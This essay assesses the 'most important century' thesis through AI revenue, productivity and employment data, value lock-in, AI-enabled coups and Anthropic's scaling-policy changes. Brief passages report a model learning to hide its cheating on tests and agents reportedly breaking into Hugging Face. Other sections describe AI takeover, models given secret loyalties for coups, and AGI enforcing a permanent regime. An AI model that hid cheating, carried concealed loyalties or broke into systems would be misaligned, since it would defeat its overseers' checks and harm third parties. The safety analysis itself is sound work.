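Between December and May, Anthropic's run-rate revenue grew fivefold while the share of firms using AI hardly rose. Most of the new revenue therefore probably came from heavier use by firms that already used AI, or from customers who left a rival. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that most of the company's revenue comes from the tokens its models process, and a smaller part from subscriptions. By April, more than 1,000 businesses were each paying Anthropic over $1 million a year, according to Neowin's *Anthropic's revenue run-rate surges to $30B, surpassing OpenAI*.

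Narayanan and Kapoor's stages predict this pattern of heavy use in some firms and little or none in most others. But proponents expect it too, because they think agents will take over software work first, so it doesn't favour either side yet. It would be more useful to know whether a hospital or a builder that starts using AI goes on to use it as heavily as software companies do.

### Productivity and the building boom

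American labour productivity, or output per hour worked, grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). That rate scales up a three-month rise of about 0.9% to a year, and such figures are volatile. Over the full year, productivity rose 2.1%, according to the title of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

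Growth has picked up somewhat since the 2010s. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI's effect on national productivity appears small so far, and that the recent pickup probably reflects causes that predate generative AI. They did most of their analysis in June, before the strong third quarter.

If AI were raising productivity, productivity should be growing faster in the industries that use AI most. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) sorted industries into three groups by their exposure to AI. Productivity seems to grow faster in the more exposed groups, but the trends in all three have stayed fairly steady over time.

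The information sector, which includes publishing, telecommunications and data centres, looks different. Its output per worker grew by 13.7% in the year to mid-2026, compared with an average of 7.7% since 2010, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). The sector produces roughly a twentieth of American output, so the extra six percentage points would add only about 0.3 points to national growth. Part of the gain may also come from data centres adding chips, which raises output per worker even if nobody works differently.

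Building data centres raises economic growth whether or not AI is useful, because statisticians count the buildings and servers as investment when companies buy them. EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* reports an estimate by Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo. Such estimates depend on how they treat imports. When an American company imports a server for $1 million, statisticians add that amount to investment but subtract it as an import, so domestic output doesn't change. Soto and colleagues allow for this and still find a meaningful contribution in 2025 and early 2026, though in some quarters imports cancelled much of it.

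Aschenbrenner predicted the investment boom, but investors also put large sums into railways and fibre-optic cables, which were normal technologies in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. The boom shows what companies expect from AI. Wiblin estimates that they are spending about $600 billion on AI in 2026 and will need about that much revenue every year to earn a good return.

### An estimate from conversations

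Anthropic used 100,000 conversations with Claude to estimate how much AI could raise productivity. It had Claude estimate how long each task would take a professional without AI and how long it had taken with AI. Claude's estimates averaged about 90 minutes per task without AI, with a time saving of about 80%. Anthropic then weighted each task by its share of American wages, assumed no gain on tasks that did not appear in the sample, and added up the results. It calculated that AI could raise labour productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points a year for ten years.

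Saving 80% of the time makes a task five times as fast. Anthropic adds up gains as logarithms, and the natural logarithm of 5 is about 1.6. A total gain of 0.18 over the decade therefore equals an 80% time saving on about 11% of all paid work.

Acemoglu used the same theorem and estimated that total factor productivity, which covers capital as well as labour, would rise by 0.66% over a decade. Anthropic's equivalent estimate is about 1.1% a year, or roughly 16 times as much. Nearly all of the difference comes from their assumptions about the number of tasks affected and the savings on them.

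Anthropic's main assumption is that within ten years the entire American economy will use AI for every task in the sample. But it also assumes that the models never improve, which lowers the estimate. Claude had no data on how long people spent checking or correcting its work after a conversation ended. Randomised trials have generally found smaller time savings, between 14% and 56%, and at least one found a loss of time. Gend's *ChatGPT, Claude and Productivity* reports that Anthropic later lowered its estimate to about 1.0 point a year to allow for tasks the AI fails at.

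Even growth at the higher estimate would not show that an explosion was coming. American productivity would grow about 3.6% a year, which is impressive, but a very successful normal technology might achieve the same. Productivity grew 2.1% over the past year, which doesn't refute the estimate, since most firms have yet to adopt AI.

### Young workers and everyone else

The best-known employment study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses payroll records from ADP, which processes wages for employers. It followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million employees each month, and sorted occupations into five groups by how far language models could do their tasks.

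Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. About half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms rose by about 6%. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and did not appear where people mainly use it for help.

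In response to an earlier version of the study, Iscenko and Millet (2026) argued that the case for blaming AI was flawed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, it is smaller in national surveys, and some of it predates ChatGPT. But it was 15% in July 2025 and has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which makes high rates a less convincing explanation.

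Findings from other countries are mixed. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Youth hiring there had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something other than AI was at least partly responsible. A Brookings review of recent research concluded that the evidence is inconclusive and that claims of harm to particular groups are premature.

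These findings are consistent with both views. Amodei warned that AI might put most people out of work, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected jobs to change gradually. A normal technology can eliminate one kind of entry-level job, as earlier office machines did, and an AI system on its way to replacing everyone would probably start with the same jobs. The studies would be much more informative if the gap spread to experienced workers.

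### The economy as a lagging indicator

Proponents have reasons for not expecting much in the statistics yet. In their account, the feedback loop starts inside AI companies, and Jones's weak links could hold back most of the wider gain until AI takes over the last tasks. Accounting adds a further delay, because a firm that spends a year retraining staff and rebuilding its software bears the cost immediately, while the benefits appear in its output later. Soto and colleagues note that measured gains from earlier technologies of this kind came years after the investment. AI that can do nearly all research might therefore exist for some time before productivity jumps.

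A sceptic can fairly complain that this makes the thesis hard to refute. Weak productivity growth in 2026 is compatible with it, and weak growth in 2030 would be too, because a proponent could always say that the last tasks were still to come. The complaint is strongest against anyone who treats Anthropic's revenue as confirmation but dismisses ordinary productivity figures as out of date. It is weaker against Kokotajlo, who has given dates for milestones that can be checked without waiting for economic growth.

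The slow view has a similar problem, because its comparison with electricity would fit decades of weak growth and also a boom at the end of them. Rinehart (2026) told a Senate committee that gains on individual tasks do not automatically turn into measurable gains in productivity or wages, which is true on either view. The two sides disagree about how long the delay will last, and they can test that only by choosing thresholds in advance. The thresholds below are rough, but each is far enough from the latest reading that crossing it would be meaningful evidence.

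| Reading by the end of 2028 | Latest reading | Would count against slow diffusion | Would count against fast diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue of the leading AI company | $68 billion, at Anthropic's third-quarter rate | over $1 trillion | under $200 billion |
| Share of US firms using AI | 17% to 20% | over 50%, with heavy use outside software | under 30% |
| US productivity growth over two years | 2.1% in the past year | over 4% a year while output is also rising | about 2% a year |
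| Productivity in exposed industries | steady trends | a gap that widens every year | no change |
| Jobs in exposed occupations | 19% gap at ages 22 to 25 | large falls among experienced workers | the gap closes |

The condition about output matters because productivity can also jump in a recession, when firms lay off their least productive workers.

Readings in the last column would count against the view that today's revenue is the start of a rapid change across the whole economy, but they would not refute every early forecast. Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches the best experts at virtually every cognitive task is November 2028, so he could be right about AI even if that year's productivity figures look ordinary. A company that had replaced its engineers with AI by early 2028 but was improving its models no faster by the end of that year would be stronger evidence against his forecast.

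## Whether a fast transition would settle the long-run future

Revenue and productivity can show how fast the economy is changing, but not whether the effects will last. The industrial revolution changed nearly everything, but later generations still decided most of what followed. A proponent who calls this the most important century, rather than a very important one, has to argue that something will be settled this century that later generations can't undo.

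### The odds against any one century

MacAskill made the best-known case for doubt before he came to expect a century of progress in a decade. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), he noted that the people who cared most about the very long-run future tended to believe they lived at its most influential moment. Many of those he knew seemed to put the chance above 30%.

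In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) defined a time's influence as the good a person can expect to do by spending a given amount of resources then, instead of investing them for later. Influence in this sense depends on people knowing enough to use their opportunities. A hunter-gatherer who could have shaped all of later history, with no way of knowing it, lived at a pivotal time but had little influence.

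He then asked how likely it is that people alive today are among the million most influential who will ever live. If a hundred trillion people are still to come and we know nothing else about our position, the chance is one in 100 million. To raise that to one in ten, we would need evidence about ten million times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. He put the equivalent ratio for a medical trial that just reaches statistical significance at about three.

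He also argued that anyone who concludes that they live at the crucial moment should suspect their own reasoning, just as someone who deals a pack of cards in perfect order should suspect that nobody shuffled it. As early as the third century BC, the Chinese statesman Li Si told the king of Qin that he faced "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

MacAskill also argued that later people will probably know more. A well-educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, and would have done better to pass money on to us than to spend it on improving the distant future. We may be in a similar position. Invested money also grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years at a 5% return.

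He thought the best reply was that growth is now unusually fast and can't stay so for long. Someone who gives only a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of fast growth should still give a 10% chance that it falls in the 10,000 years around us, which is one in a thousand for each century if spread evenly. To raise this century's chance to one in ten, evidence about AI would then have to favour it by a factor of about 110, instead of ten million. Informal arguments and trend lines might conceivably provide that much. The low starting odds are therefore a good reason to demand specific evidence, but they can't settle the question by themselves.

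### How MacAskill's view moved

In 2025 MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that the next five to ten years are special because AI is growing from a tiny part of the economy into a large one, which can happen only once. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he estimated that this century will remove about a third of the variance in the future's value. Cutting the variance by a third reduces the standard deviation, which measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread, by only about 18%.

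This is a large change from calling the hinge claim "quite unlikely", but MacAskill still thinks most of the future will remain open after 2100. If millions of centuries lie ahead, a century that settles a third of the variance is probably the most important, although a later one could settle more. He states the one-third figure as his view, without deriving it.

He expects most of the reduction to come from something other than human extinction or AI takeover. He thinks human extinction, the usual example of a permanent effect, would more likely than not be followed eventually by another species' civilisation if other mammals survived. If none emerged, he puts the chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe at about 50%. On these estimates, space would stay empty in only about a quarter of cases. For someone who thinks the replacements would be as good as we are, preventing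 extinction is worth about 75% less than it first appears.

### How an arrangement could last

The fullest argument for permanence is *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, which Forethought dates to October 2022, the month before ChatGPT appeared. They call something locked in once far fewer outcomes remain likely than before, even if society keeps changing. They argue that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve detailed goals exactly, and to run institutions that pursue them for millions or even trillions of years.

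MacAskill explains the method by imagining a dominant power that wants to keep a constitution forever:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to make enforcing it its goal.
2. It gives the AGI control of the government, or builds soldiers and police robots that obey the constitution.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places.
4. It regularly reloads the original to check that working versions have not drifted.

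The last step would be like asking James Madison what he meant, instead of having judges interpret the text two centuries later.

Keeping many copies protects information because errors rarely damage most of them at once. Suppose there are eleven copies, each with a one in a thousand chance of damage in any year, and once a year a program compares them and corrects any that differ from the majority. The chance that six or more fail in the same year is about 5 in 10 quadrillion, so the chance of losing the original over a billion years is about one in two million.

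That calculation assumes the copies fail independently. A war, a determined attacker or a flaw in the comparing program could damage them all. The copies would also preserve mistakes, so if the first AGI misunderstood the constitution, the misunderstanding would be permanent.

The third requirement is that no rival can overturn the arrangement. This would hold if one power dominated all the others, or if several signed treaties that their automated armies enforced. It would also hold if nobody could conquer space settlements, as MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine.

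A ruler would not need all of this at the start. MacAskill imagines a government that secures itself for ten years, uses those years to secure the next twenty, then the next forty, and so on. He calls this lock-in escape velocity. It works only if the chance of failure falls with each stage. With a constant 10% chance of failure per stage, a regime would have about a 6% chance of getting through the 27 stages needed to pass a billion years. If the chance instead started at 10% and halved at each stage, the regime would have about an 81% chance of lasting indefinitely.

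### Coups as the near-term route

A small group could begin such a sequence by seizing power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described how this could happen. Like MacAskill and Moorhouse, they worry that AI could replace the soldiers and officials who can now refuse to help with a coup.

"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways a coup might happen. The leader of a country or company could commission AI systems that obey only that leader. Someone who builds the systems could hide a secret loyalty in them, which would remain after an army adopted them. Or a few people at an AI company could have exclusive access to systems much better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy and weapons design. The paper's proposed remedies include training AI to refuse to help with coups, having outsiders inspect models for hidden loyalties, and giving several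 institutions access to the best systems.

The possibility of a coup is the most concrete part of the case, because a coup would not require a dominant world power or settlements in space. But many people who seize power soon lose it, so a coup would not by itself amount to lock-in. A new dictator would still have to secure each later stage against other nuclear-armed states and opponents at home.

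### Why it might not hold

Early AI regimes would have to establish themselves when technology was changing fastest. MacAskill expects upheaval to fade as society runs out of major things to discover, but until then new weapons or ideologies could bring down whoever was in charge. The Qin dynasty, which Li Si served, unified China in 221 BC but fell about fifteen years later.

Outside attack is the hardest threat to remove. Karnofsky accepts that societies might go on competing indefinitely even if technology removed the other causes of instability. The economist Robin Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, complains that MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* mixes up two possible processes: an immortal power could take over and forbid change, or competition without a central ruler could make the fittest values the most common. Under competition, the outcome could be stable and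 predictable, but nobody would have chosen it, and campaigning for better values now might achieve nothing.

Karnofsky answers that this century might decide whether the world ends up with rulers who make their values permanent, with unrestrained competition, or with a society that protects its freedom to change. Preventing the first two would then matter enormously, even if nothing else became permanent. He also argues that lock-in becomes more likely over time, because an open society has to keep rejecting it but may never escape after accepting it once.

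The second argument supports the claim that lock-in will happen eventually better than the claim that it will happen soon. If the chance of lock-in were 0.1% a year, it would be about 63% likely within a thousand years but only about 7% likely by 2100. To argue that lock-in is likely this century, a proponent has to show that AI sharply raises the yearly chance, as a coup or a decisive military lead might.

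### Further revolutions, and danger that never ends

Even a transition with permanent effects might not be the most important one. Readers objected to Karnofsky in 2021 that several more changes as large as the industrial revolution could follow AI before civilisation became stable. Another reader replied that later revolutions of that size were more likely than not, but that AI might speed up history so much that many of them would also happen this century. Karnofsky gave the claim in his series' title a 15% to 30% chance of being true in some sense.

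Suppose five transitions lie ahead and each decides a fifth of the future's value. A project that makes the first go 1% better then improves the whole future by 0.2%, instead of the 1% it would if that transition decided everything. The project is worth a fifth as much, and the first transition is no more important than the other four. But a donor who had thought the project a hundred times better than the next-best one would still think it twenty times better. The first transition is also the only urgent one, since people can prepare for the others later.

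The number of transitions matters more to someone choosing between spending resources now and saving them. MacAskill rejected the reply that our time might be enormously influential without being the most influential, because people could then save resources for a more influential time. Saving works only if the resources, and people who share the saver's aims, survive the first transition. An AI takeover or a coup could eliminate both.

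Whether the danger ever ends makes far more difference. The philosopher David Thorstad has questioned the idea of a "time of perils", a short period of high risk followed by lasting safety. The table shows how the expected gain from removing the first period's risk depends on whether such safety follows, assuming that civilisation could last ten million centuries and that each dangerous period carries a 10% risk of ending it.

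| What lies ahead | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| One dangerous century, then safety | 1 million centuries |
| Five dangerous transitions, then safety | about 660,000 centuries |
| The same danger in every century | 1 century |

If there are five dangerous periods instead of one, the gain falls by about a third. If the danger never ends, nearly all of the gain disappears, because some later disaster would soon undo the success. The case therefore depends much more on the world becoming safe and stable at some point than on this being the "most important century".

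Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, also disputes the explosion itself, and argues that its defenders rely on growth assumptions they have not adequately supported. He points to ideas getting harder to find, research steps that can't be hurried, and physical limits. He was answering philosophers who wrote before language models. Ho and Whitfill have since tried to measure the returns to AI research, but their ranges still include values at which the feedback loop would fade, so their work makes Thorstad's objection more precise without answering it. The objection weakens the case for permanence only indirectly, because an AGI-enforced constitution requires AGI and someone with the power to install it, and both could arrive gradually. An explosion would mainly make it easier for one group to get far enough ahead to install one.

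The two sides often misunderstand each other, partly because they mean different things by importance. Roussos, Adler and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Article*, tested six existing definitions of the "hinge of history" and one of their own. They asked whether each focused on what people can do, helped with decisions and had implications for resources. None fully met all three criteria.

### Whether the newer arguments show permanence

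Most restatements since 2023 contain little about whether a fast transition would settle the long-run future. Davidson's models and the forecasts of automated AI research end once AI is far ahead of people. *AI 2027* assumes in one of its endings that nobody can reverse an AI takeover. Aschenbrenner asserts that a dictator with robot police could rule forever, but he is mainly arguing about which country should get ahead.

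MacAskill and Moorhouse give their reasons in a few short paragraphs. Religions and states have lasted for centuries partly because people could copy scriptures and constitutions unchanged, and AI could let a regime copy its officials' loyalties as well. Two countries could have a machine enforce a treaty even after both regretted it. Parents could alter their children's minds to make them keep a faith. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe what might become possible but do not say how likely any of it is. The main exception is *Persistent Path-Dependence*, where MacAskill argues that rulers would want to use such methods and gives his estimate of a third.

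The case for permanence still rests largely on work from before ChatGPT. Language models have since provided evidence on two of its steps. A developer can already copy a model exactly, as the argument requires. Making a model reliably pursue a written constitution is much harder, and Anthropic appears to be missing its own target for this. Researchers could also test for drift now by giving agents a fixed constitution, having them train several generations of successors, and measuring how far the last generation departs from the first.

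## What changed when proponents joined AI companies and government

Several people who made the case for a pivotal century have changed jobs. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, now helps write the constitution that Anthropic gives its model Claude. He previously spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he came to lead the team that produced Cotra's and Davidson's reports. Carlsmith (2025) recalls in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that the team summed up the hypotheses it was investigating as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad".

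| Person | From | To | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | OpenAI | independent forecasting | April 2024 |
| Christiano | non-profit research | US AI Safety Institute | April 2024 |
| Karnofsky | Open Philanthropy | Carnegie Endowment, a think tank | 2024 |
| Aschenbrenner | OpenAI | his own investment fund | 2024 |
| Karnofsky | Carnegie Endowment | Anthropic | January 2025 |
| Carlsmith | Open Philanthropy | Anthropic | November 2025 |
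| Cotra | Open Philanthropy | METR | by early 2026 |

Kokotajlo left OpenAI because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He also refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose equity that made up most of his family's wealth as a result. OpenAI later said it would not take such equity back. Christiano became head of AI safety at a government institute that evaluates advanced models.

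Karnofsky's reasons had a lot to do with his marriage to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, Karnofsky (2024) explained that he no longer made grants, and that it was a problem if people thought he did, especially given his marriage. In *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband*, Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported that he had joined the company in January to work on its safety policy, had once been Dario Amodei's roommate, and had sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. So he already had close ties to AI companies, and a conflict of interest, when he wrote the "most important century" series, before he joined Anthropic.

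Holden Karnofsky explained why he joined Anthropic in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025. He said that neutrality is the main thing a non-profit can offer, and that he had none to offer wherever he worked.

### From vigilance to a list of projects

In the 2025 interview, Karnofsky called the "Call to Vigilance" the "lamest part" of his 2021 series because he had no actions to recommend when he wrote it. In early 2023 he began to fill that gap with posts on Cold Takes about what companies and governments could do. He wanted companies to invest in safety research and security, avoid hype, and prepare for hard decisions. He thought governments might be crucial later but should proceed cautiously for the time being.

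By 2025 he had a list of 39 projects. When he wrote the series, safety researchers mostly theorised about systems that did not exist, and nobody could tell whether the work was succeeding. Now they can run experiments. For example, they can train a model to have a secret loyalty, of the kind Davidson and colleagues fear could be used in a coup, and see whether their tests detect it. They can also work out how to stop a model from helping with biological weapons, or give it a way to end a conversation it seems to dislike.

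He had also become less interested in persuading people. He told 80,000 Hours that if something transforms the situation, it probably won't be "because someone said something or wrote something". He expected a serious incident or new evidence of danger to have more effect.

This helps with the weakest part of Karnofsky's original argument, the claim that people alive now can tell which actions would improve the outcome. But a project's measurable results may not last. Karnofsky acknowledged that a model which cheats less in tests may only have learned to hide its cheating. Most of the projects also address dangers of the next few years, so someone who thinks later centuries will matter just as much could support nearly all of them. His recent writing relies much less on the claim about the whole future than his writing in 2021 did.

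### The promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy applied one of these ideas at a company facing commercial competition. Karnofsky developed the idea in 2023 with Christiano and METR. A company would say in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous, and which protections the company would need by the time a model had them. For instance, by the time a model could help an ordinary person make a biological weapon, the company would have to make it hard to trick the model into giving that help.

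Anthropic adopted the first such policy in September 2023, committing to pause training or delay release whenever its ability to build stronger models "outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures". Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that the original policy let Anthropic relax its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a catastrophe. The second version also let Anthropic relax them if any competitor was about to reach the same level of ability without equivalent protections.

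Some of the plan worked. Anthropic (2026) says the policy led it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. The company activated stricter protections in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of Anthropic's. California, New York and the European Union now require companies to publish broadly similar policies.

The thresholds worked badly. Anthropic's models came to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were ambiguous. By the time such studies end, stronger models are available. Governments also did less than Anthropic had hoped. The think tank RAND judged that the highest level of security, meant to stop the most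 capable states from stealing a model, was not yet possible.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which drops the commitment to pause. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors, which includes keeping its existing protections, from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the stronger protections are now in the second group. In exchange, Anthropic promised to report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including some it uses only internally. It also promised to publish a list of safety goals, which it can miss without having to pause.

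The change matters particularly for automated AI research. Under the old policy, once a model could do the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, the company had to explain how it had reduced the resulting risks to an acceptable level. Version 3 sets a later threshold, when a model could fit two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one, and only recommends that companies then make a strong argument for safety. Anthropic therefore relaxed its rules for the ability that would start an intelligence explosion, when its leaders thought they might well reach the higher thresholds within two years.

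### Karnofsky's defence and Mowshowitz's reply

Karnofsky led the work on version 3 and had been pushing for something like it since February 2025. He argued that securing models against hostile states would require a pause, perhaps of years, and that a pause by Anthropic alone would achieve little. He had told 80,000 Hours that too many competitors don't believe in the risks or don't mind them, and would welcome a rival dropping out. He compared the situation to being surrounded by tigers, where fighting back isn't a failure to cooperate.

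Karnofsky also thought the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgement. If finding that a model is dangerous would force the company to stop, everyone has a strong reason not to find it. He said he had felt this pressure himself, although he didn't think it had led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions. His argument is good, but it is also an insider's testimony that commercial interests put pressure on risk assessments. Version 3 reduces the pressure by making an alarming finding less disruptive, which also means that Anthropic can report a high risk and carry on.

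Replying in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that Anthropic should admit it would not keep the commitment, and preferred an admission now to a quiet change just before a release. But he argued that Anthropic had still broken a promise that people had relied on. Anthropic staff had used the policy to answer critics and recruit people who cared about safety. He quoted Oliver Habryka, who said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them like a sailor tied to a mast. In an earlier exchange, Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at the company, had scolded someone for doubting that the conditions for a pause were clear.

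Mowshowitz concluded that people should treat Anthropic's new "commitments" as intentions. He also worried that a company which says cooperation is impossible makes it harder for others to cooperate. Drake Thomas, one of the Anthropic employees he quoted, defended version 3 but accepted that he and others had shown poor judgement in making the earlier promises sound so firm.

The evidence that Anthropic changed its position is much stronger than the evidence that Karnofsky changed his mind after the company hired him. His own words offer some evidence that he did. In 2024 he described his work as designing "precommitments" to have protections ready or to pause until they were, and a year later he was calling the unilateral pause a misunderstanding. But METR's original 2023 proposal already let a company continue if its competitors did, provided it openly admitted that this was unsafe. Habryka,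 who thinks Anthropic broke a promise but was right to abandon the old policy, also noted that Karnofsky had previously described that policy as a weaker commitment than many other employees did.

Williams and Freund disliked version 3 at first but came to think it better than a promise nobody would keep. They also said that a company which says only collective action can solve the problem ought to push much harder for regulation, as Amodei did later in the year. Mowshowitz promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for a long time and the pause seriously hurt the company. In November, Anthropic postponed a training run until it had strengthened its security. This is the kind of step the old policy promised, but a delay of about six weeks is probably too short to meet his condition.

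### Helping to build what you fear

When Carlsmith joined Anthropic, he believed that the technology it builds had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's entire future. He wrote that nobody has an adequate plan for making superintelligence safe, and that a wiser world wouldn't let any company try to build it. He doesn't think cures for diseases or economic growth justify the risk. In his view, the only viable justification is that someone else would build superintelligence anyway.

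His first reason for working there is that only a leading company can study the most capable models, publish evidence that they are dangerous, and show that a safety measure is practical before a government requires it. He thinks the world would be worse without Anthropic, though he is less sure of this than he would like. He doesn't think his decision depends on whether he is right about that, because a person can do good work inside an institution that does harm overall. He also wanted to see firsthand the process he had been writing about.

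Carlsmith takes the objections seriously:

- The company may speed up the race, and it will have reasons to resist limits on AI.
- It already employs a large share of the people who work on AI safety, who may then be reluctant to criticise it.
- His joining might suggest that he approves of everything Anthropic does.
- The most dangerous AI would probably be one that disobeys its constitution, so writing a better constitution might not help.

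He responded to the last point by arguing that even a model that follows its instructions could do terrible harm if those instructions were subtly wrong. He added that the constitution also affects how people can misuse a model.

He took some precautions before starting, such as publishing his views and arranging to write freely about AI, with Anthropic's approval needed only for writing about his work there. He also planned to stay in touch with people who disagree with the company and to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave. He did not turn down equity. One reader of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* on the forum LessWrong asked why not, arguing that someone who evaluates Claude's constitution shouldn't stand to lose a lot of money by concluding that further training is unsafe. Another reader thought the essay made a complete argument against taking the job.

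The argument for joining Anthropic is weakest where it relies on the company doing the right thing at great expense. Carlsmith said he was wary of such stories and wished he were more confident that Anthropic would drop out of the race if that became the right choice. Less than four months later, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause.

### A letter, a statement and a survey

In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026, staff at rival AI companies asked the US government to help develop tools for slowing AI development, something Karnofsky had thought most of the industry didn't want. All 1,134 people who signed by the end of the first day worked at companies building frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Amodei was among them. Willison (2026) later reported 1,324 signatories, including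 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki.

The letter asked for the means to slow down if necessary, but did not call for a slowdown yet (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). It came a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Altman said the attack had forced OpenAI to pause training, and that companies might have to pace development to give society time to adapt (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). OpenAI's statement, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says AI development may one day speed up so much that the world will need to pace it.

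In July 2025 Karnofsky said he would look foolish if everyone turned out to be secretly hoping to slow down, and that he would be amazed if this were true of Elon Musk. Fourteen months later Musk, Altman and Hassabis all supported Amodei's call for a slowdown. This doesn't prove Karnofsky wrong, because supporting the call didn't commit them to slowing down, and the attack on Hugging Face may have changed their minds. But it does weaken one of the main premises behind version 3, that Anthropic's rivals would keep racing. If they would have agreed to limits, Anthropic lost something it could have bargained with when it gave up its promise to pause.

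On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of racing to be first to build the self-improving AI it warns about. The organisers also cited Anthropic's abandoned promise to pause. More than 1,000 people had signed within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The Next Web reported that signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster.

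Sacks made nearly the opposite complaint when he called Amodei's proposed rules regulatory capture. The statement's signers think Anthropic goes too fast, while Sacks thinks it wants the law to hold back its competitors. Both could be right, because a company can develop models as fast as it can until the rules arrive and still hope the rules will favour it. Whether the rules would favour it depends on their details. A waiting period before using a much stronger model would burden the leading company most, but expensive audits would be harder for a small company to afford.

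Insiders also expect more from AI than the public does. In surveys that Anthropic carried out in August 2026 and published in October, 91% of the staff who responded thought AI would be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they disagreed mainly about how far progress would continue. By the end of November, AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but the proof is early support for the staff's view.

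### Better evidence or bent judgement

The gap between insiders and everyone else may exist because insiders know things that outsiders don't, or because their financial interests and friendships affect what they believe.

Proponents who work at AI companies learn some things before outsiders do. The record of pretraining loss that OpenAI published in November showed a sharp change from February onwards, so the company's researchers could have seen the change months before anyone outside. But private evidence can be hard to interpret. METR's staff saw internal data at Anthropic and found that much of it fitted several explanations.

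Money does not seem to explain the belief that AI is close and dangerous. Kokotajlo was willing to lose most of his wealth and kept his early forecasts. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, two months before he would have received any equity. Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, but his warning was unlikely to raise its value.

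Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). They agreed about the danger, but only Coxon left. If self-interest affects insiders' judgement, it is more likely to affect their belief that their own company should keep building than their view of the danger. That belief lets them keep their jobs, equity and influence, and outsiders can't easily check it. Wiblin, who interviewed Karnofsky, estimated that the Karnofsky family's stake was worth tens or possibly hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. It is probably worth far more now, since Anthropic's quarterly revenue has grown twelvefold in a year.

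Karnofsky accepts that this concern is legitimate. He says he has never cared much about money and would pause AI worldwide if it were up to him, but he tells people to judge his arguments rather than trust him. Wiblin replied that outsiders often lack the information to do that. Outsiders were better placed in 2021, when anyone could check Cotra's calculations or Roodman's growth curve. Carlsmith recalls that Open Philanthropy wanted thoughtful readers to be able to follow its staff's reasoning and find the mistakes, even if they didn't trust the staff. How much AI is speeding up a company's research can be checked only by the company and the outsiders it gives access to.

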